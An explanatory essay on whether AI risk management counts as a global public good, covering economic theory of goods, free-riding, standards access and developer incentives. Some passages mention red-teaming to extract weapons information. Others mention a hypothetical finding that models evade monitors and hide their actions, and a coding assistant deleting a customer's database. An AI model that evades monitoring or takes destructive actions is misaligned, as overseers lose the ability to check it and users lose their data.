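# AI risk management as a global public good: the arguments for and against exclusion

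## What a global public good is, and what exclusion means in AI

AI risk management is the work of finding, judging, reducing and governing the harms that AI systems can cause. Many researchers and governments call it a global public good, meaning roughly that its benefits reach most of the world and nobody can be excluded from them, and they want its results open to all. Others think some of it should stay within a company, an alliance or a group that follows agreed rules, because sharing can spread dangerous capability, reward those who contribute nothing or give up a lead.

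In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a US government agency, to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. For a year agency staff red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to get dangerous information out of it. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic reported that, in a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East, and Anthropic needed another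 tool, which analyzes flagged conversations together, to identify them as harmless.

Anthropic planned to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers (the companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models of their time), as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. This was a middle course between keeping the classifier as a selling point and publishing every detail. The NNSA had already written the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and kept other information secret. As a result, access varies by group. The NNSA keeps its secrets, Anthropic has the list and the classifier, other companies may copy the approach, and the public gets a description and some percentages.

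### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number of people can enjoy. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it at acceptable cost. A landowner can fence a field, but someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbours from using its light. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good. The table pairs an everyday example of each with an international one from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

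| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread; a cross-border oil reserve | Common-pool good: the fish in a village lake; ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a cinema; a satellite network | Public good: a streetlight; a stable climate |

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that no one can practicably keep anyone out. The boundaries between types of goods are not sharp. For example, a cinema is non-rival only until it fills up.

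Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying a good that others supply while contributing less than one's share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150, so each would gain 25 by splitting the cost. But if Sally pays, Bob gains 100 by holding back and only 25 by contributing. If she doesn't pay, he gets 0 by holding back and loses 50 by buying the station alone. Bob does better by holding back in either case, and so does Sally, so neither builds the station they both want. If Bob valued it at 160, he would build it alone, which is one reason the way a good is supplied matters. Blomquist and colleagues see the same structure in AI safety, where a company bears the cost of its precautions but can't capture all of the benefit.

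### What makes a public good global

A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach most of the world. The eradication of a disease is one example. By contrast, fire protection in Lower Manhattan does nothing for Californians, and national defence mostly serves one nation.

Distance matters because the usual answer to Bob and Sally's problem is a tax, and no one can impose a tax on countries. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that private interest would never build lighthouses, since nobody can make passing ships pay a toll, and that the state should pay for them with a compulsory levy. Even a state finds this hard to do well, because citizens have a reason to understate how much they value the good. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), writing about climate policy, concluded that neither markets nor governments have a mechanism that deals effectively with global public goods.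 He called the obstacle to a climate treaty the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 peace that made states sovereign. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and a state that stays out still benefits from the emissions cuts that others make. Nordhaus counted the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a case of free-riding.

The phrase "global public good" is also often used loosely. Barkin and Rashchupkina (2017), in *Public Goods, Common Pool Resources, and International Law*, argue that writers often apply it to anything that requires international cooperation, including many common-pool resources, which need different law. Boats take too much from an ocean fishery, so a treaty has to limit their catch, whereas a public good is undersupplied, so a treaty has to get somebody to pay for it.

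Writers on AI use the term "public good" just as loosely. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, calls both a subway and AI itself public goods, although a subway can exclude people with ticket gates and an AI company can exclude a customer by closing their account. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, argues that societies should manage transformative AI as a global public good. This is a proposal about how to treat the technology, and it leaves open what kind of good it is now. The claim that AI is a public good needs different support from the claim that it should be managed as one. For example, even if a safety technique costs nothing to copy, it doesn't follow that its owner ought to publish it.

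### Excludability is often a choice

Somebody usually decides whether people can be excluded from using knowledge, which is not true of streetlights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of a steam engine is a public good once people know it, unless a patent protects it. Technology can also change whether a good is excludable. Anyone with a receiver could once tune in to a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets a broadcaster lock listeners out. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* therefore treats non-rivalry as the primary property and excludability as something that can change. Its example is CORE Econ's own free online textbook, which the publisher could charge for but chooses not to.

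The holder of a new AI safety technique can exclude others from it in several ways. Secrecy keeps everyone out until an employee leaves or another laboratory discovers the same technique. Copyright covers the code and the text but not the idea, so a competitor may write its own version. A patent publishes the invention but forbids others to use it wherever the patent holds. A licence lets chosen users use the technique on stated terms, and a state can classify information and prosecute those who pass it on. Any of these can make a non-rival good excludable, which turns it into a club good that only members share.

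Exclusion tends to weaken over time. Blomquist and colleagues expect intellectual property to restrict safety knowledge only for a time, in a field where researchers have long posted their papers openly. A company can publish a secret method later, but it can't take the method back once it has published. The same goes for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the international spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Anyone unsure whether to share a safety method thus has some reason to wait, though other companies may run their models without that safeguard in the meantime.

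Excluding people from a tool is also different from excluding them from its effects. Anthropic can restrict access to its classifier, but when Claude refuses to help someone build a bomb, it can't exclude a person in Nairobi who has never used Claude from being a little safer. Blomquist and colleagues make the general point that lower risk can be a public good even when the tools that produce it are excludable or rival, and that each tool has to be classified case by case.

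### The parts of AI risk management

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk management as the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and governing risks. Dividing risk management into research, standards, evaluation, incident reporting and protective measures helps in considering who may have access to each part.

Research produces knowledge of how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, with input from more than 100 contributors, divide this research into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and building societal resilience. They made resilience a separate area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them.

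A safety standard is a written, agreed requirement for how AI systems are built, tested, secured or monitored. Standards can be legally binding or voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, had more than two dozen signatories by December 2025.

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, before or after release. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming like the NNSA's. Red-teaming can require special access to the model, so a developer that withholds access may prevent outsiders from checking its safety claims.

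Incident reporting means recording and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. Protective measures are meant to prevent a system from causing or enabling harm. They include classifiers, continuous monitoring, and identity checks on users, as well as measures outside the AI system, such as DNA suppliers screening orders for dangerous sequences.

### Exclusion from what, and by whom

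"Exclusion" can mean keeping a party from safety knowledge, a model, a market or rule-making. People often argue about these together, although a party can be excluded from one and not the others.

Exclusion from knowledge covers unpublished research, secret test results and incident data that companies keep internal. The NNSA's classified information is an extreme case. Much safety knowledge is far less sensitive, and Casper, Mindermann and colleagues think competitors could share much of it, such as risk thresholds, with little or no loss of competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information.

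Developers exclude people from models to varying degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists releasing models in stages to small groups, providing access through an online service the company controls, vetting users, and closing accounts that criminals use. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls.

Exclusion from markets stops a party from buying or selling. A government can forbid its chipmakers to export to a rival, or ban a foreign AI product at home. Blomquist and colleagues describe the US restrictions of January 2025 on international AI technology transfer as "exclusion mechanisms" that could divide the world into haves and have-nots. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) argues that export controls and "technological blockades" have failed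 to contain AI and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The conference is based in Beijing, and the report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, who have an interest in the matter. The complaint that market exclusion can damage cooperation on knowledge still deserves an answer.

A party excluded from rule-making has to live under rules it had no part in writing. This kind of exclusion is harder to see than a ban. The meeting behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus had participants from 13 countries, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations, by comparison, has 193 members. Absence isn't always exclusion, though, because a government may be invited but have no specialist to send.

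The distinctions matter because a reason for one kind of exclusion seldom justifies another. The fear that a bomb-maker would study the NNSA's indicators is a good reason to keep the list secret, but it has no bearing on whether Brazil gets a vote on testing standards. Whether outsiders can gain entry also matters. Conditional exclusion ends when the outsider meets stated safety conditions, as when a vetted laboratory gains access to a restricted model. An embargo aimed at a country itself may leave its developers no way to end it.

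Developers, states, alliances and standards bodies all have some power to exclude. Developers control their own research, model weights and customer lists, but they can't stop a competitor from building a similar model. States can go further by classifying information, licensing exports, closing their markets and overruling a developer that would rather share. Alliances extend that reach, since an export ban does little if a friendly country sells the same equipment. Standards bodies lack a state's enforcement powers, but they decide who sits on the drafting committee, and some sell the finished text under copyright, so a small company may have to pay to read the rule it is supposed to follow.

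## Which parts of AI risk management are public goods

In 2024, four groups of experts each called a different thing a global public good: AI safety, AI itself, the ability to govern AI, and scientific knowledge about AI. These differ in who can have them and who can withhold them, so a good argument for sharing one may not apply to another.

### What the four statements call a public good

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. In September 2024, a group that included the Turing Award winners Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met in Venice and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They reasoned that states must recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global, but they didn't define AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues take the phrase to cover safety protocols and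 ways of verifying them. The reasoning supports the narrower claim that people everywhere benefit when a catastrophe that would harm them all becomes less likely. They don't necessarily gain access to the protocol that made it less likely, because a laboratory can keep that to itself.

The Venice group wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for independent safety research through funds that would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, printed in full an earlier wording that put the target at a third. The group also suggested that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Excluding countries from markets in this way is compatible with calling safety a public good, as the group does, because a country that loses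 customers abroad can still benefit from a safer world.

Later that month 21 scientists and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Bengio sponsored with Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. They called for open science and a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, and Blomquist and colleagues read them as treating scientific knowledge as the public good. But the declaration applies the phrase to AI itself, in a point headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", which is about building systems that benefit humanity and serve the UN's development goals. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, similarly told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be an international public good, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported.

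At the same conference a year earlier, Wang, Jia, Zhao and colleagues presented a Chinese working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* (2024). According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats the capacity to govern AI as a public good because countries learn from each other's policies, and one country's use of a good rule doesn't stop another from using it. Two of the report's authors also appear to have co-written the Blomquist paper, so this summary is probably fair.

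The fourth statement came from the UN Secretary-General's expert group on AI, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. In the summary of its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group applied the phrase to pooled scientific knowledge, which it thought countries could gather most efficiently together. It also recommended an exchange for AI standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund and a framework for training data. Blomquist and colleagues count all of these as layers of public goods. The summary doesn't go that far, and the label is doubtful for the fund, which would pay for things that run out, such as computing time.

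### The good and the tools that supply it

Blomquist and colleagues wrote their March 2025 paper partly to organize these statements. The 16 authors, who work at Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, note that not all of them agree with every point. They start with the older problems of climate, peace and pandemics. For each, they ask what the core good is, what people gain from it, what it spares them, why it is non-rival and non-excludable, and which tools help to supply it.

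It is useful to separate the core good from the tools used to provide it. For peace, the core good is global stability, and the tools include arms control treaties, early warning systems and peacekeeping forces. A peacekeeping battalion is rival because it can't patrol two borders at once, but the peace it keeps is non-rival. The same can hold for AI. Engineers who make a model safer are scarce, but one person's benefit from that safety doesn't reduce anyone else's.

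The paper then lists seven candidates for the core good in AI. Four come from the statements: technical safety, scientific understanding, governance capability, and the infrastructure to develop AI. Participants at a workshop in December 2024 added human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity. The paper does not choose between them, but it divides the field into technical, knowledge and institutional levels and identifies an obstacle to sharing at each. Technical safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, expertise is concentrated in a few places, and there is a shortage of staff who could put good governance into practice.

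Their case for non-excludability is weaker than their case for non-rivalry. They observe that technical safety standards "can be shared globally" and that people can have open access to scientific knowledge. Both points are true, but a good that can be shared may still be excludable. A film can be shared globally, yet cinemas can turn away people without tickets. Somebody could withhold most of the seven candidates in the same way. Human agency is also a doubtful case. The authors hold that nobody can be excluded from the benefits of protected autonomy, but a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens can exclude them from those benefits, whatever safeguards other countries adopt.

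They also leave open whether scientific understanding is a core good or a tool. It can be both a tool and a public good, because "tool" describes what something is for, while "public good" describes who can use it and whether their use leaves less for others. Medical knowledge, for example, is a tool for preventing disease, and it is also a public good once a journal publishes it.

### Six items under both tests

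| Item | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | No | No, once it is public | Public good |
| Safety standard | No | Yes, if its publisher enforces copyright | Club good or public good |
| Evaluation tool | Mostly not, but a leaked test loses its value | Yes, unless its owner releases it | Club good or public good |
| Expert staff and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
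| Safe model | The weights are not; the computers that run them are | Yes, unless the weights are open | Usually a club good |
| Lower worldwide risk of catastrophe | No | No | Global public good |

A published finding is the easiest part of AI risk management to classify as a public good. Suppose a government institute tests several advanced models and reports that they often evade a certain kind of monitor. A laboratory in Shenzhen can use the result to improve its monitoring without limiting a London laboratory's use of it, and the institute can't withhold the result from anyone once it is published.

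Before publication, however, the institute can exclude others from the finding by keeping it secret. It can also publish only part of what it knows, for instance that the monitor missed certain actions but not how the models hid them. And a finding like this one identifies a problem without supplying a fix, so a developer that reads it still needs people who can build a better monitor.

Access to evaluation tools depends even more on the owner's choice. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, would work as well for ten companies as for one, but Anthropic decides who gets it. Governments have started to encourage owners to share such tools. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, participants backed a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary platform for technical resources and good practice, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Its usefulness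 will therefore depend on what the owners of good tools choose to share.

Unlike software in general, tests of AI models are partly rival, because one careless user can spoil a test for everyone else. Once a test's questions and answers enter a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. This is a non-commercial reason to keep some questions secret. An institute can withhold the questions and still publish the scores, so the test stays excludable while the findings become public.

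Expert staff and computing power are private goods. An engineer who spends a month testing one company's model isn't testing another's, and a chip in use isn't available to another researcher. In 2024, none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body called this a rough indicator because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that AI mainly uses. It considered it unrealistic to promise everyone computing power that even rich countries struggle to get, and instead proposed a fund to provide a minimum. Countries can subsidise computing power in this way, but it remains a private good. Free publication therefore does much less for a country without staff or chips than for one that has both.

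A safe model is harder to classify. Its weights are a file, which anyone could copy without harming the original. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access, so the model is a club good, though it becomes slightly rival when too many customers want the same computers. Publishing the weights would turn the file into a public good. But a closed model's safety depends partly on the classifier that screens conversations and the staff who close criminals' accounts, and the download includes neither. A developer that releases such a model may therefore give the public a capable model that is less safe than the one it sold. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI itself to be both safe and a global public good in the economist's sense.

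A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is the only benefit of AI risk management that is non-excludable whether or not its providers choose to share it. Safeguards that make an AI-assisted pandemic less likely also protect people in countries that paid nothing for them. This holds for harms that spread. Blomquist and colleagues also count failures of AI-dependent infrastructure among the risks that cross borders, which seems too broad. If one country's AI-run power grid fails because of a local fault, the damage falls mostly on the people connected to it, so preventing that failure is a national public good. A flaw in software that many countries share, however, might affect them all at once.

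The IDAIS scientists' claim therefore holds for the reduction in risk, but not for every method that produces it. Anyone arguing that a developer ought to publish a method must show that publication would lower the risk further, or that the developer owes the method to the public for another reason.

### Standards: free to copy, but not always free to read

Safety standards are meant to be followed by as many companies as possible, yet their publishers often sell them. EN 18286 is a recent European example. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard to support the EU's AI Act. The announcement came from CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations that write standards at the European Commission's request. EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have, meaning the responsibilities,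 procedures and records with which a company controls how it builds and maintains its AI. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, gives AI for hiring, policing and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk systems.

A standard of this kind gains legal weight once the European Commission has checked that it reflects the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the company meets the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply by another route, but it must then show that it meets those requirements. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard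 on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German version of EN 18286 from €149.80. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) also offers a paid PDF download. These prices are negligible for a frontier developer. Smaller companies will need several standards, since others on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow, but even ten at DIN's price would cost about €1,500, far less than setting up the quality system EN 18286 describes.

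The price matters more to people who have no product to sell. A trade union might want to check whether the maker of a hiring tool meets the standard, and a researcher might want to compare the standard with American practice. Copyright also restricts what buyers can do with the text. A regulator in Dhaka would need permission to put a Bengali translation online, even though people in Europe could still use the standard just as before.

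The EU's highest court has dealt with part of this problem. In 2018 two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that supported EU rules on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The law on access to EU documents lets an institution withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless disclosure serves an overriding public interest. On appeal, the organisations argued that the standards had no valid copyright and that such a public interest existed.

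On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice accepted their argument about the public interest and annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling didn't abolish the copyright. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) correctly stressed this on the day of the judgment, though the standards bodies have an interest in that reading. The Court established a right to obtain the documents from the Commission, but it didn't order anyone to publish all harmonised standards free of charge, and it gave readers no right to republish or translate them.

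The four standards had nothing to do with AI, but the ruling's reasoning depends on legal effects, which EN 18286 has had since October 2026. Someone who asks the Commission for it therefore has a strong case. A draft has no legal effects yet. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text closest to the subject of both catastrophic and everyday harm, was still a draft in May 2026, out for comment among the organisations' members. DIN listed the draft of EN 18286 at €149.80 too, while it was open for public comment until 20 April 2026, although some standards bodies let people read drafts on screen for free during the comment period. The ruling still gives readers the firmest right to a text once it has legal effects, when they can no longer change it. There has also been a complaint to the European Ombudsman about who sits on the drafting committee.

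Standards bodies have a serious reason to charge for their standards, because drafting takes years of meetings and sales help pay for the work. If the text were free, readers could free-ride. But charging also excludes people who could have used the text at no extra cost to the publisher. A safety standard is also more useful when many people use it, because customers and inspectors in different places can then work from the same text. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence counted 117 AI standards from the main international bodies by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, and found that "safety", "fairness" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions across them. Charging for access makes it a little harder to agree on one set of definitions worldwide.

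When the law gives a standard special force, it seems clearly right to make it free to read, and governments that rely on the text can make up the lost income. The EU already does something similar with its code of practice on general-purpose AI, which anyone can read on the Commission's website. Whether to allow free republication is a harder question, because it could remove most of the sales income at once. In both cases, whether a standard is a club good or a public good depends on who pays for its drafting rather than on the nature of the text.

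### How much of the benefit a developer captures

One objection to calling safety a public good is that companies already pay for it because they profit from it. A hospital will choose the model that gives fewer wrong answers, a scandal drives customers away, and a court may order a careless developer to pay damages. If developers capture most of the benefit, the market will supply safety much as it supplies reliable cars, and there is less need for governments to intervene or for companies to share their safety work.

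Blomquist and colleagues claim only that companies can't capture the *full* benefit, so the disagreement is about how much they fail to capture. Suppose a precaution costs *c*, and is worth *u* to the developer's customers and *t* to third parties, meaning everyone else. The developer recovers a share *a* of the customers' benefit through prices and a share *b* of the third parties' benefit through reputation and lawsuits. The developer gains from taking the precaution if *au* + *bt* is greater than *c*, while society as a whole gains if *u* + *t* is greater than *c*.

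Suppose a developer recovers 80% of what a precaution is worth to its customers and 10% of what it is worth to everyone else, and that every precaution costs €10 million. A fix that stops a model from inventing medical doses might be worth €15 million to customers and €5 million to others. The developer would recover €12.5 million, so it makes the fix. A safeguard against help with biological weapons might be worth €1 million to customers and €50 million to others. The developer would recover only €5.8 million, so if it cares only about profit, it won't build the safeguard, even though the total benefit is five times the cost. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them much. Whenever a company recovers little of the value to outsiders, the precautions it neglects will be those that mainly protect them.

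The developer probably recovers much more from customers than from third parties. A business whose coding assistant deletes its database knows what happened and whom to blame. It can complain, switch supplier or sue for breach of contract. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and the hospital closes, its patients have no contract with the developer. They may never learn which model the criminal used, and they would have to show a court that the attack wouldn't have succeeded without it.

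Misuse also puts customers' wishes in conflict with other people's safety. A customer who wants to build a weapon would pay more for a model without safeguards. The conflict is milder for honest customers, but safeguards sometimes get in their way too. When Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, it inconvenienced Anthropic's users, while most of the people the classifier protects have never had an account. This means *u* can be negative in the arithmetic, in which case competition for customers pushes a developer towards weaker safeguards.

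Liability could close some of the gap by raising *b*. It may work well for moderate harms, but it works less well for catastrophes. A company worth €500 billion can't pay for €5 trillion of damage, so even a perfect court could make its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss. Reputational losses are also limited, because once a disaster is bad enough to ruin a developer's reputation, a worse one can't add to the loss. The public may also turn against careful companies along with the careless one. Some developers do take costly precautions to protect outsiders, whether because their staff care about it or because they expect stricter laws otherwise. This is evidence that profit isn't their only motive, but it doesn't show that the market rewards them for it.

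Customers and third parties aren't always easy to tell apart. In the high-risk uses that EN 18286 covers, the customer is often an employer or a police force, while a bad decision harms a job applicant or a suspect. An employer may not notice that a hiring tool wrongly rejects good candidates. The applicant suffers but didn't choose the tool and can't switch to another.

The market also works imperfectly for customers. A hospital may be willing to pay for a safer model but unable to tell which model is safer. An independent test or certificate can solve much of this information problem without any company giving away its methods. Third parties face a different problem because they aren't part of the transaction, and even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

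The objection is therefore strong for the everyday reliability that customers notice and weak for large harms to outsiders. In both cases, a lower worldwide risk is still a public good. A shipowner who builds a lighthouse for his own fleet profits from it, but every other ship can also steer by the light. His profit affects how likely he is to build the lighthouse and how bright he makes it.

Blomquist and colleagues worry that if everyone treats safety as a global public good, companies will have to give away what they paid to develop and will therefore invest less in safety. That worry is reasonable for features that win customers, such as a technique that cuts errors in medical advice, because a competitor who copied the technique would take away the reward. It applies much less to a safeguard against weapons-making that customers don't pay for. A developer that shares such a safeguard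 gives up little revenue, and competitors that adopt it inconvenience their own users in the same way and lose the advantage of being laxer. Commercial reasons for secrecy are therefore weakest for the methods that do most to protect the public, and a developer that wants to keep one secret needs a different reason, such as the danger that attackers would study it.

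## Free-riding and the ways safety can be supplied

Developers can leave shared safety research unfunded even when it is worth several times its cost to them as a group. Suppose there are ten developers, and a unit of research costs its funder 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten, including the funder. The unit is worth 3 to the group, but the funder loses 0.7. If each developer looks only at its own returns, nobody pays.

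Even if the others promise to contribute, a developer does better by not paying. If each of the ten funds a unit, each pays 1, receives 3 and so gains 2. A developer that drops out while the other nine continue pays nothing and gains 2.7. All ten have the same incentive to drop out, so none of them pays and each misses the gain of 2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same temptation among companies, which benefit when competitors tighten their security but would rather not pay to tighten their own. Countries likewise welcome restrictions by others on dangerous capabilities but want to keep their own development advantages.

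Now suppose one of the ten is much larger than the rest and has more to lose from an accident, so that a unit is worth 1.2 to it. It pays 1 for a net gain of 0.2, and the other nine get a total of 2.7 for free. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged" because at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it whatever the others do.

A privileged group can still buy too little safety research. If a second unit is worth only 0.9 to the large developer and 0.3 to each of the others, the large developer stops after the first, although the second would give the group 3.6 in benefits at a cost of 1. The large developer may also resent the nine that pay nothing, but keeping the research from them would save it nothing, since the unit costs 1 however many developers use it, and would deprive them of 2.7 in benefits. Free-riding alone is therefore a weak reason to withhold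 safety knowledge. Withholding helps the developer that pays only if the threat makes others contribute, which is the idea behind trade penalties for free-riders, or if the others are rivals that gain at its expense.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may form a privileged group in AI safety. A great power has a whole population to protect, so it benefits far more from lower risk than a company does. It might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own sake, keep its technological lead, and still make other countries safer. Blomquist and colleagues warn, however, that great powers acting separately may push each other into a faster race, which would offset some of the benefit.

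### Five types of supply

The ten developers' problem assumes that every unit of research counts the same, whoever pays for it, which often isn't true. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five types by whose effort determines the supply. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced Barrett's classification in a blog post and applied part of it to AI. The table gives Barrett's types and remedies, with an AI case for each.

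| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's example | Remedy | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | The single largest effort | Asteroid defence | Agree what to do and who pays | Discovering a safety method |
| Weakest link | The least careful participant | Disease eradication | Universal minimum standards, sometimes with financial help | Security of the least careful developer |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Limiting climate change | A treaty setting each party's share, with rich countries helping poor ones | Total safety research |
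| Mutual restraint | Everyone refraining from something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Treaties, norms and customary law | Not racing ahead of safety tests |
| Coordination | Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Choosing a common standard | Common test methods |

Discoveries are best-shot goods. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, nobody needs a second discovery, and ten half-funded attempts may all fail where one well-funded attempt would succeed. Barrett's remedy is funding. Enforcement isn't normally a problem, because a free-rider can't undo the discovery once somebody has paid for it.

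Security is closer to a weakest-link good. If four companies hold models that could help a terrorist build a weapon, a thief needs to steal from only the one with the worst security. Here a free-rider does real damage, and the careful companies can't make up for its weak security by spending more on their own.

Much research advances through many small contributions rather than a single discovery. People repeat experiments, look for flaws in monitors and test models in languages their developers neglected. This is total effort, and the ten developers' arithmetic applies most directly here because each developer can tell itself that its share won't be missed.

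Restraint requires no spending, but a developer that delays a model for testing may lose its lead and its customers to one that skips the tests. Barrett expects enforcement to be hard for goods that depend on restraint. Common test methods are much easier to supply, since an institute that wants to compare its results with everyone else's already has a reason to use them. The main difficulty is getting enough users at the start.

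AI Impacts used only two of the five types. Its post classed technical problems, such as keeping control of a very capable system, as best-shot goods, and expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve them if those governments weren't racing. It classed the race itself, and the danger that one country would capture the benefits of superintelligence for itself, as problems of mutual restraint. It offered the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a model for this restraint. That taboo has held since 1945 and grew partly out of a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean.

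The post assumed that governments would lead AI development, though it acknowledged that they did not in 2016, and companies still lead it today. This weakens the optimistic half of the argument more than the pessimistic half. A government that defends its territory from an asteroid captures much of the benefit, but a company that prevents a worldwide catastrophe captures little. Companies, like states, are tempted to race.

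Blomquist and colleagues use three of the types: best shot, weakest link and total effort. They discuss racing but don't treat restraint as a type of supply, and they leave out coordination. They place safety assessment standards under total effort, comparing them to the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals, and they worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

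Whether a safety standard is only a coordination problem depends on what it requires. A common format for reporting test results needs only coordination, because nobody gains by using a format that others can't read. But if a rule requires developers to spend three months testing each model, each developer would like the others to obey it and would gain by breaking it. Such a rule needs enforcement, which creates a real risk that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. If governments publish the rule without enforcing it, few companies will probably follow it, even if the standard is good.

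### The least careful of four developers

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Now suppose that developers need a safety method to get their chance down to 1%, and that three of them keep the method from the fourth, whose chance stays at 10%. The overall chance is then 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 12.7%.

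The three careful developers could try to make up for this by improving their own models. But even if they cut their own risk to zero, the overall chance would fall by only 2.7 percentage points, to 10%. Giving the method to the fourth developer instead would lower it by 8.7 points. Each developer's care reduces the overall risk, so this isn't strictly a weakest-link good, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fourth developer.

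The careful developers might gain by paying the fourth to adopt the method. Suppose a disaster would cost each of the four 100, so that cutting the risk by 8.7 percentage points is worth about 8.7 to each. If adoption would cost the fourth developer 12 in slower releases and lost sales, it would lose about 3.3 by adopting the method and won't do so without help. The other three could cover that loss and still gain far more than they paid, although each would prefer the other two to pay. Barrett's remedy of minimum standards with financial help for some participants fits this case.

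Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods and one undiscovered flaw might affect all their systems. If all four systems failed in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1% with the method shared and 10% with it withheld, so sharing would still help. But the disaster might be worse, because four systems would fail together. Sharing one method could also make joint failures more likely if everyone came to rely on a single monitor with a blind spot, which is a reason to develop and share several methods.

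The arithmetic also assumes that the fourth developer can and will use the method. The developer may lack the staff or computing power the method requires, or the method may annoy customers. If there is only an even chance that the developer will use it, the expected benefit of sharing falls by half, to about 4.4 points. The calculation ignores the possibility that the method would make the fourth developer's models more capable, which could raise the risk again.

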